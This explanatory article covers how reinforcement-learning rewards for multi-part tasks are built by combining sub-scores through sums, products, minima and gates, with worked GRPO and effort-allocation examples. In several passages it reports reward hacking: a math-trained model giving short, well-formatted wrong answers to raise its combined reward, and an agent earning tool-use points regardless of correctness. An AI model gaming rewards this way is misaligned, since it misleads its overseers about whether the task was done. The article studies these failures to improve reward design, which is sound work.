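# Reward design for multi-part tasks: how combining sub-scores shapes reinforcement learning

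## How is a reward built out of sub-scores?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring function scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have long used this method for games and robot control, and now also use it to make large language models better at solving mathematics problems, writing programs and answering medical questions.

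Many of these tasks have several parts. A coding agent may have to fix a bug, add a test that would have caught it, and update the documentation. A grader can score each part separately, but the training algorithm needs one number for the whole attempt. The score for one part is a *sub-score*, which runs from 0 to 1 unless the text gives another range. The function that combines the sub-scores into one number is the *aggregation rule*, and the choice of rule affects whether the agent learns to update the documentation at all.

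### From reward to behaviour

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. Its *policy*, in practice usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each action it could take in that state. A number comes back after the action, and this is the *reward*. Most of the tasks discussed below end at some point (the game is over, the answer is complete), and one run from start to end is an *episode*. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *return* from step t as the sum of the rewards from there on:

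G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a small incentive to earn rewards sooner. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In the simplest setup, the reward is 0 until the model finishes its answer, and then the whole answer receives a single score. One complete attempt, sampled from the model during training, is called a *rollout*.

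How does a number change behaviour? Policy-gradient methods do it directly. They run the policy, see what return followed, and shift the network's parameters so as to make the actions just taken more or less probable, in proportion to that return. The classic version, REINFORCE, makes this update:

θ ← θ + η · Σ_k γ^(k−1) · G_k · ∇ log π_θ(a_k | s_k)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a_k more likely in state s_k. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update raises the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowers that of actions that lead to low returns. The task enters the formula only through G. If an attempt fixed the bug but ignored the documentation and still earned a high return, the update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the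 omission.

"High" needs a reference point, since with rewards between 0 and 1 even a poor attempt has a return above zero. Practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly what the policy would have earned anyway, and the difference is the *advantage*. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, and most of the language-model experiments in the following sections use it or a close relative. The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

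A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

This is the *group-relative advantage*. In the basic version, every token of rollout i receives the same A_i. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while later work often uses 8 or 16.

If the four rollouts in a group earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squared deviations add up to 0.20, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The published formula doesn't specify whether to divide the sum of squares by the number of rollouts, as here, or by one fewer, as statisticians do for samples. Software that divides by one fewer gets a standard deviation of 0.258 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. Either way, training makes the third rollout less likely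 even though it earned 0.4, because that reward is below the group's mean.

If all four attempts had earned 0.4, every deviation would be zero and the group would produce no update. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) exclude such groups when they analyse how informative a reward is. So the first things to check about an aggregation rule under GRPO are whether it gives the attempts in a group different rewards and how it ranks them. The gaps between rewards matter too, although dividing by the standard deviation distorts them in ways that need separate discussion.

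### Where sub-scores come from

Most sub-scores in this literature come from four sources. A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and checks the output, giving a score of 0 or 1. A rubric judge, usually a language model, compares an answer with a written checklist of criteria (the *rubric*). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt. A process reward model is a trained network that scores intermediate steps separately, such as those in a mathematical argument; this score is called the *process reward*. A milestone check checks the environment and records whether the agent has reached an intermediate point, such as unlocking a door or submitting a form.

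### The rules

Write s₁, …, s_n for the sub-scores of one attempt. The most common rule by far is the weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

A weighted average with equal weights is a plain average. Sums and averages, weighted or not, are *additive rewards*, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls this linear form the default for rubrics. In programming, the share of unit tests passed is an additive reward with equal weights. In the explicit version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave criteria labelled essential a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Meeting one important and one optional criterion therefore adds as much to the reward as meeting one essential criterion. This is an example of *compensation*, in which high sub-scores on some parts make up for a low one elsewhere.

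The *product reward* multiplies the sub-scores:

R = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n

The *weakest-link reward* keeps only the lowest:

R = min(s₁, …, s_n)

The *all-or-nothing reward* is 1 if every part succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the sub-scores are graded, this reward needs a pass mark, and the choice of pass mark can matter a great deal.

A *gate* multiplies an ordinary reward by a switch:

R = m × (weighted sum), with m = 0 if an essential part fails and m = 1 otherwise

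One attempt at the coding task fixes the bug and adds the test perfectly but doesn't touch the documentation, so its sub-scores are (1, 1, 0). Another does a middling job of all three and gets (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

| Rule | (1, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0 | 0.216 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing, pass mark 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with a gate on the documentation, pass mark 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

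Averaging gives the attempt that skipped a part a slightly higher score than the middling attempt. The product, the minimum and the gate all give the middling attempt the higher score. All-or-nothing scoring gives both attempts the same score, but lowering its pass mark to 0.5 would raise the middling attempt's score to a full 1.

The product and the minimum give the same order here, but the product shrinks with every imperfect part. Ten parts at 0.6 have a product of about 0.006 and a minimum of 0.6. The minimum depends only on the lowest part and switches abruptly when another part becomes the lowest, so some designers smooth it. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), which trains controllers for the plasma in a fusion device, uses a weighted average that gives exponentially more weight to the lowest sub-scores. With an illustrative coefficient of −5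 in the exponent, (1, 1, 0) scores about 0.013 and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6. The fusion team chose this form because a plain weighted sum lets the controller trade one objective for another.

A gate's effect depends on which sub-score it checks. If the gate checks the bug fix instead of the documentation, the attempt at (1, 1, 0) keeps its 0.67. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images and mark each criterion as essential or additional. Their gate cancels the reward if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. Leaving aside a rescaling step that comes first, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) would keep its 0.6 under this gate if only the documentation were essential, but would get nothing if all three parts were. A second gate cancels the reward for faults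 such as repetition loops. The most common gate in practice is probably the simplest, which checks whether the final answer is correct. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) recommends gating on correctness once the agent starts to game a reward with several components.

Designers can also nest the rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria in a medical checklist into two to five groups. Each group adds its combined weight to the reward only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In the coding example, if the test and the documentation formed one group and all three parts had equal weight, (1, 1, 0) would score 1/3, because the fix would count in full but the test would not count without the documentation. The method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that voids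 the group whatever else the answer contains. The reward is therefore a sum of products, each of which contains a gate.

Some designers don't write a formula for combining sub-scores. Gunjal and colleagues tried a second version in which the judge reads the whole checklist and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The judge still combines the items somehow, but nobody can look up how much a missing item lowers the rating.

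The profile (1, 1, 0) can arise in real training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted to giving short, well-formatted wrong answers. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers meant it to measure. A single episode in one training run shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often.

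### When the strict rules are the same rule

When every sub-score is either 0 or 1, as with unit tests and yes-or-no criteria, the product, the minimum and all-or-nothing are the same rule. Each gives 1 if every sub-score is 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining choice is whether to count the parts that passed, require all of them, or mix the two, as with a gate or the grouped checklist above. An experiment that multiplies binary scores is therefore also an experiment on the weakest-link (minimum) reward.

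The product, minimum and all-or-nothing rules give different rewards again when sub-scores can include half marks. Yu and colleagues let their judge give 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need interpretation. An attempt that scores (1, 0.5, 0.5) then earns 0.25 under the product, 0.5 under the minimum, and 0 under all-or-nothing with a pass mark of 1.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes a common variant that turns each judgment into a pass or a fail and then counts the passes. Binary sub-scores alone don't make the rule strict, because the reward is still a sum. It also produces more ties than adding the original scores.

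### Two places where scores get combined

So far we have discussed combining several criteria for one result. Rewards are also combined across the steps of an episode, which is easier to overlook because the designer doesn't have to do anything to make it happen. Standard reinforcement learning defines success in terms of the return, which adds up the rewards from each step, whatever formula produced them.

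In the coding task, either the designer or the algorithm could combine the sub-scores. If the grader waits until the agent has finished and then scores all three parts, the designer can choose any rule in the table. If the grader instead gives each sub-score as the agent completes that part, the algorithm adds them up, and with no discounting the return is 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 1.8 for (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The designer has then chosen an additive reward, perhaps without noticing. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO with this structure. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

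A designer can combine scores one way across criteria and another way across time steps. Suppose an agent must keep several quantities on target and receives a weakest-link reward at each step. Over three steps it might earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0, because it completely lost control of one quantity at the end. Its return, the sum of those rewards, is 1.8. A steadier agent that earns 0.5 at each step has a return of only 1.5. Taking the minimum stops one quantity from making up for another within a step, but it doesn't stop good steps from making up for a disastrous one. To prevent that, a designer has to change how the return is calculated, which means changing the algorithm as well as the reward function. When a language model gives one answer and receives one score at the end, there are no step rewards to combine, so only the rule across criteria matters. Long agent tasks usually involve both rules.

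### Which rule makes an agent do every part?

In *sub-goal neglect*, a trained agent persistently fails to attempt or complete one required part of a task while scoring well on the others. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticizes linear aggregation because many slightly positive scores can hide a single very low one. Judging by the table, a minimum, a product or a well-placed gate seems to be a simple remedy, since each ranks the attempt that skipped the documentation last.

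The table compares two finished attempts, but an agent in training can learn only from attempts it actually makes. Suppose the agent has never updated the documentation, and a group of four rollouts scores (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The average gives rewards of 0.67, 0.33, 0.67 and 0, so GRPO reinforces bug fixes and tests. The minimum, the product, all-or-nothing and the gate on documentation all give every rollout zero, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

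## When do sums, products and minima teach different behaviour?

Suppose the coding agent can fix the bug, add the test and update the documentation in a single attempt, and that doing all three takes no more effort than doing one. Every rule then gives its highest reward to (1, 1, 1), so a fully trained agent does all three under any of them. The choice of rule starts to matter when something keeps the agent from reaching (1, 1, 1) every time. The agent may have too few steps or tokens to do every part well. Two parts may conflict, as when documentation has to be both complete and short. Which parts succeed may depend on chance. Training may stall before the agent has learned every part, as it would for the agent that had never updated the documentation.

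### What an improvement on one part is worth

Let each sub-score be 0 or 1, and let p_i be the probability that part i succeeds. If the weights add up to 1, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

E[R] = w₁p₁ + … + w_n p_n

When the agent raises p_i by a small amount, the expected reward rises by w_i times that amount, whatever happens on the other parts. This holds even if the parts tend to succeed or fail together, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

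Under a product, the gain from improving one part depends on the others. If the parts succeed independently, the expected reward is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n, so a small rise in p_i increases it by that rise times the product of the other probabilities. The third objective is the lowest of the probabilities, min(p₁, …, p_n). Raising the lowest probability raises this objective by the same amount until another part becomes the weakest, and improving any other part has no effect. This differs from taking the minimum within each attempt, for reasons shown in the second worked example.

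The table shows the gain in expected reward per unit of extra success probability for an agent that succeeds at the fix 90% of the time, at the test 50% and at the documentation 10%.

| Objective | Fix (0.9) | Test (0.5) | Documentation (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, each weight 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Lowest probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the sum, the agent gains as much by polishing the bug fix as by learning to document, so it does whichever is easier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the problem as "Equal reward, unequal cost". A medical checklist can give the same weight to a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes a language model almost no effort. Verma encountered this problem with a reward that summed points for how an agent used its tools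 and points for a correct answer. The additive reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the model earned the behaviour points whether or not its answer was right, so it could make up for a lower score on one part with a higher score on the other.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also derives the incentive for its grouped checklist. For each unit of added probability of meeting one criterion, the expected reward rises by the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probabilities of meeting the group's other criteria. If a group of three criteria carries half the weight and the model meets them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, improving the third adds about 0.41 per unit (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), while improving the first adds only 0.09 (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). The calculation assumes that the model meets the criteria independently, which the paper calls idealized.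 One misunderstanding of a question can easily make an answer fail several criteria at once.

The product's main weakness also follows from its formula. If two parts have a success probability of zero, every product of "the other probabilities" includes a zero, so a small improvement on any single part doesn't raise the expected reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the reasoning steps of language models, tries to avoid this with factors that can't reach zero. For each of four kinds of low-value step, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, a solution made up entirely of redundant steps would keep half its reward. Another factor favours short solutions. It multiplies the score for useful steps, so a short solution with no useful steps earns nothing, whereas a bonus added for brevity would still reward it.

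These rates say what an improvement is worth, but the size of a training update also depends on how often the agent already succeeds. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the relevant formula for a method that scores a reasoning trace by the probabilities the model then assigns to the tokens of an answer. If c_i is the probability of token i and f is the aggregation rule, the update that makes token i more likely has the weight

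(∂f/∂c_i) × c_i

For an average of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so the token that the model already predicts well gets nine times the weight of the other. Counting the tokens equally in an average therefore doesn't produce equal pressure to learn them, even when the agent's resources aren't scarce. The geometric mean, which for two tokens is the square root of their product, gives both the same weight, 0.15.

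### Dividing four units of effort

Suppose the agent has 4 units of effort, such as steps or tokens, to divide among the fix, the test and the documentation. If it spends a, b and c units on them, they succeed independently with probabilities a/2, b/2 and c/6, each capped at 1. The documentation therefore needs three times as much effort as either of the other parts for the same probability of success.

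Each unit of effort adds 1/2 to the success probability of the fix or the test, but only 1/6 to that of the documentation. Under an equally weighted sum, the agent therefore puts all 4 units into the fix and the test, 2 into each. Under the product, it maximises abc/24. The difficulties enter only through the constant 24, so the best split is equal, with 4/3 units on each part. To maximise the lowest probability, the agent makes all three equal to p, which takes 2p + 2p + 6p = 4 units, so p = 0.4.

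| Objective | Effort on each part | Success probabilities | Parts completed on average | All three completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Product | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.22 | 1.56 | 9.9% |
| Lowest probability | 0.8, 0.8, 2.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.20 | 6.4% |

The agent trained on the sum completes the most parts but never the whole task. It shows sub-goal neglect even though it is fully trained and its reward gives the documentation the same weight as every other part. Training on the lowest probability prevents this neglect, but the resulting agent still completes the whole task less often than the agent trained on the product, because it allocates 2.4 units, more than half the budget, to the hardest part.

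With 6 units of effort, the sum and the product both put 2 units on each part. This gives (1, 1, 0.33), and the agent completes the task a third of the time. The minimum gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and a completion rate of 21.6%. With 10 units, the agent can complete every part, so all three objectives lead to (1, 1, 1). An experiment that compares aggregation rules on a task the agent can comfortably finish may therefore find no difference, even if the rules lead to very different results on a tighter budget.

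The zero in the first row also depends on how effort turns into success. So far, each unit of effort on documentation has raised its probability of success by the same amount. If returns diminish instead, so that the probabilities are the square roots of a/2, b/2 and c/6, the sum gives about (0.93, 0.93, 0.31) with 4 units, and the agent completes the task 26% of the time. The product gives (0.82, 0.82, 0.47) and 31%. Under the sum, the agent still puts too little effort into documentation but no longer skips it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, state the general condition, which economists call the Inada condition. If the first bit of effort on each part has an unlimited rate of return, every part receives some effort. Without that condition, an agent may abandon a part completely. Documentation may well behave like the square root, since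 a line or two takes little effort, but a part such as a proof, which is worthless until the agent has put in a lot of work, does not.

A designer can build some of this steepness into the reward. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* transforms a sub-score before adding it to the others. In the settings it used, each point below a threshold counts double, and gains above the threshold grow only logarithmically. The experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A larger model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the answers from the model trained with the transformation in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. But the plain sum weighted both scores equally,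 so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the transformation from the effect of giving harmlessness more weight. The next section covers whether heavier weights alone could be enough.

### Averaging before or after combining

Imagine two policies for a task with two parts. The first completes both parts in half its episodes and neither in the rest. The second always completes exactly one part, chosen at random. Each policy completes each part half the time.

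| Measure | Both or neither | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each part | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average of the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum of the averages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the per-episode minimum | 0.5 | 0 |

The two policies differ only in the last row. The second never finishes the task, but any objective computed only from each part's average success gives both policies the same score, however strict the formula. With two binary sub-scores, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the parts tend to succeed together. The product of the averages is 0.25 for both policies. The covariance is +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second, so the average products in the last row are 0.5 and 0.

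The same distinction affects the first worked example, whose third objective is the minimum of the averages. If a trainer instead takes the minimum of the three binary sub-scores in each rollout, the average of that minimum is the probability that all three parts succeed, which is the product. The agent then learns the product's split and completes the task 9.9% of the time. A per-rollout minimum would produce the (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) split only if those numbers were quality grades that the agent reached every time, rather than chances of success.

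*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines *scalarised expected returns* as averaging each objective across episodes and then combining the averages, and *expected scalarised returns* as combining the objectives in each episode and then averaging the results. The two methods give the same result when the combining rule is linear, but can rank actions differently when it is not. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example with a product. One action leads to scores of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always leads to (1, 1). The first action's averages are (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25, so it beats the second action's 1 if the designer averages first. But the first action's product is 0 in every episode, so the second action wins if the designer multiplies first.

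Average scores can also meet a pass mark when individual outcomes don't. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) includes a lottery that gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. If a user needs at least 3 on both objectives, the average of (3, 3) is good enough, but the lottery falls short half the time.

The right order depends on who receives the results. The 2014 survey recommends averaging first when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate, and combining first when each episode serves a different person or happens only once. A patient, for example, goes through a course of treatment once and doesn't benefit from the average patient's outcome. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give an example that suits averaging first, a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use,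 throughput and delay. In the coding task, combining first suits a user who needs a complete change on this occasion.

Standard training of language models automatically combines sub-scores before averaging, because the grader combines them within each rollout. Training on the minimum of the averages takes more work, because the trainer has to estimate each part's success rate over many rollouts and then reward only the part that is currently lowest. In long tasks with step-by-step rewards, combining first is harder. The *Practical Guide* explains that many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and that a non-linear rule applied to the totals can't be split this way. The agent's best next action depends on what it has already earned, so it needs a record of its accumulated scores.

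Mertens and colleagues add the option of combining scores at every step and then summing, and argue that one task may call for all three timescales. They simulate a month of work in which three employees of differing skill share three toxic tasks. Leaving out random variation, the most skilled employee absorbs a dose of 17.5 a day on the worst task. The daily harm curve rises steeply only around 25, but over 30 days the doses add up to 525, above the 400 around which the monthly curve rises. Giving some of those days to the second employee lowers the first's monthly total but exposes the second to a dose of 28 on each of them. Rotation therefore scores better under a rule for monthly totals but worse under a rule for single days, and no single formula applied at one timescale captures both effects.

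*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) proves by example that a product and a sum of logarithms can favour different actions when outcomes are random. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so both formulas rank single attempts the same way, and designers may prefer the sum because it is easier to compute with. Suppose one policy earns a product of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability and another always earns 0.4. The first has the higher average product (0.5 against 0.4) but the lower average logarithm (−1.20 against −0.92). The sum of logs is the more cautious objective, and it penalises a near-zero part much more severely than the product does.

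Even the correct order doesn't guarantee that the agent learns. If every rollout in a group completes exactly one part, they all get the same reward, whether it is a sum or a per-episode minimum, so GRPO makes no update.

### Parts that earn too little, and parts that earn nothing

In economics, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that incentive pay directs workers' attention among their duties, as well as motivating them to work. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to work harder at what the tests measure, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression. Similarly, piece rates in a factory can raise output while workers let quality slip or neglect the machines.

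In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, the burden of work depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it between tasks. The worker therefore spends time on both tasks only if another hour on either would earn the same. If the employer can't measure one task, another hour on it earns nothing, so any bonus for the other task draws effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's care and helpfulness. Without any care, the job is worthless even if it's finished on time. They prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

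The owner in this proof values the job somewhat like a product of its parts, so zero care makes everything else worthless, while the pay is a linear function of one measured part. The result depends on this mismatch. The fixed wage is hard to copy in reinforcement learning. It works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. With a constant reward, every advantage is zero, so a learning agent gets no updates. The nearest equivalent is to skip reinforcement learning on the task and rely on what the model learned earlier. Their other remedy, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, is easier to apply to a system made of several models.

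How much to reward the measured task also depends on whether work on it helps or hinders the other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes in this sense when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. For an unmeasured task that the worker would do to some extent anyway, and a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best pay rate on the measured task reduces to

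α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 when effort on one makes the other harder (C₁₂ = 0.5), and 1.5 when it makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5). So if writing a test helps the agent find the bug, a generous reward for tests is a good idea even when nobody can check the fix properly.

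*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes the link to machine learning explicit, arguing that misspecified rewards are as fundamental a problem as incomplete contracts and not just a result of poor engineering. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze the case of the missing part formally. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward mentions only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that if the agent's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest value. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the reward mentions, and earn more reward.

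"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. An agent whose reward includes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, utility rises and then falls as optimization continues, whichever two attributes the reward includes.

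The theorem covers any continuous reward that increases with every attribute it includes, so changing the aggregation rule doesn't protect the attributes left out. Rewarding the product of revenue and engagement drives diversity to its lowest possible level, just as rewarding their sum does. The minimum of the two doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because raising only one may leave the reward unchanged. But the same argument applies, since the agent could spread the resources freed by reducing diversity across both revenue and engagement.

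The harm from leaving an attribute out of the reward depends on how low that attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result, that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, requires further conditions, including a sufficiently low minimum for the missing attribute. If the reward omits documentation, the worst outcome is that none gets written, but omitting a requirement to leave the user's other files alone could do far more harm. The paper's remedies are to hold the missing attributes at their starting values or to revise the reward regularly so that it includes whatever the person currently cares about most. Both require someone to know that the attribute exists.

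Wang and Huang's preprint puts omitted and under-rewarded parts in one model. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort, and the pull of each part is a blend of the evaluator's weight r_i and the designer's true weight w_i:

pull of part i = λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

An omitted part has r_i = 0. The parameter λ measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour, relative to any earlier inclination to do what the designer wants. With λ = 0.8 and a true weight of 1 on every part, a correctly rewarded part has a pull of 1, a part with half the proper reward has 0.6, and an omitted part has 0.2. An omitted part keeps some pull in this model because of the earlier inclination. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent has no such inclination, so an omitted part has no pull on it.

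Wang and Huang divide each part's pull by its true weight and predict too much effort when the ratio is above 1 and too little when it is below. The direction is sensible, but 1 isn't an exact threshold, because doubling every pull would double all the ratios without changing how effort is divided. The division depends on how each part's ratio compares with the others. A part whose ratio is slightly above 1 can still lose effort to another part that the evaluator rewards far too much.

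In the first worked example, the documentation was neglected because it took a lot of effort, even though the designer had included it and given it what they considered enough weight. Switching to a product fixed this. A product can't do the same for an omitted part, which has no sub-score to multiply, so the designer first has to find a way to measure it. Wang and Huang expect this to get harder as agents use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks, and ten tools form 45 pairs. They assume this growth in their model and don't measure it.

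### When compensation is what the designer wants

Many tasks have parts that are useful separately. If an agent translates a hundred product descriptions, ninety good ones are worth nearly as much as a hundred, but an all-or-nothing reward would count them as a failure. In the coding task, too, a user may be glad to have the fix and the test without the documentation. If each part is worth the same by itself, the sum produces the best split of effort in the first worked example, delivering 2 parts on average. A designer who chose the product to be safe would get 1.56, a loss of 22%, and one who chose the lowest-probability objective would get 1.2.

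Compensation is also right when one part can substitute for another. For example, a research agent may need to check a date that either of two archives could confirm. Sub-scores of (1, 0) are then a complete success, but a product gives 0, and an average gives 0.5 and rewards the agent for an unnecessary second search. The designer should instead use the maximum of the two sub-scores, which gives 1. If the task also has essential parts, the designer can multiply this maximum by the score for the rest of the report.

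## Can well-chosen weights make a sum prevent neglect?

If an agent skips the documentation, its designer will probably first try giving documentation a heavier weight. In the earlier worked example, the agent divided 4 units of effort among three parts, and documentation needed three times as much effort as the fix or the test. The table shows how the agent's success probabilities for the fix, the test and the documentation change as the designer raises documentation's weight and keeps the other two at 1. The columns cover the example's two versions, where a part's success probability rises in proportion to effort (constant returns) or to the square root of effort (diminishing returns).

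| Weight on documentation | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.31 |
| 2.9 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.62 |
| 3 | all efficient splits tie | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |
| 3.1 | 0, 0, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.64 |

With diminishing returns, a weight of 3 balances the parts exactly, and a small error in the weight has little effect. With constant returns, raising the weight changes nothing until it passes 3, and then the agent drops the fix and the test instead. At exactly 3, the balanced split (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) ties with other splits, including (1, 1, 0), so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

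### Policies that no weights select

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available policy does better on one part without doing worse on another. These policies make up the *Pareto front*. A designer wants the agent to reach a point on the front, and the aggregation rule determines which one. Using a weighted sum is called *linear scalarisation*. Changing the weights leads to different points on the front, but *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designer has no direct control over the individual scores. Reasonable-looking weights can still leave one score very low, depending on which combinations of scores are achievable, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

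Some Pareto-optimal policies never maximize a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which earn sub-scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) in every episode. All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first part has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Since either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, the third policy never has the highest sum. Taking the minimum of the sub-scores instead gives 0, 0 and 0.45, and taking their product gives 0, 0 and about 0.20, so both rules select the third policy.

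On a graph of the two scores, the third policy lies below the straight line joining the other two. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge, where the front bulges outwards. If the third policy scored (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

*On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) calls such limitations fundamental and argues for systems that learn a set of policies approximating the whole Pareto front, from which the user can then choose. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues) adds a practical reason. A policy's value to a user may be reducible to a single number, but writing down the formula for that number before training is sometimes impossible or undesirable.

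An agent could also choose between the first and second policies by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), better than the third policy on both parts, so the third policy is no longer Pareto-optimal if only averages count. But the coin-tossing agent still neglects one part completely in every episode, so its average per-episode minimum is 0, against 0.45 for the third policy. The third policy is still the best of these options for a user who needs both parts in the same episode, and no weighted sum will select it.

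### A game between the policy and the weights

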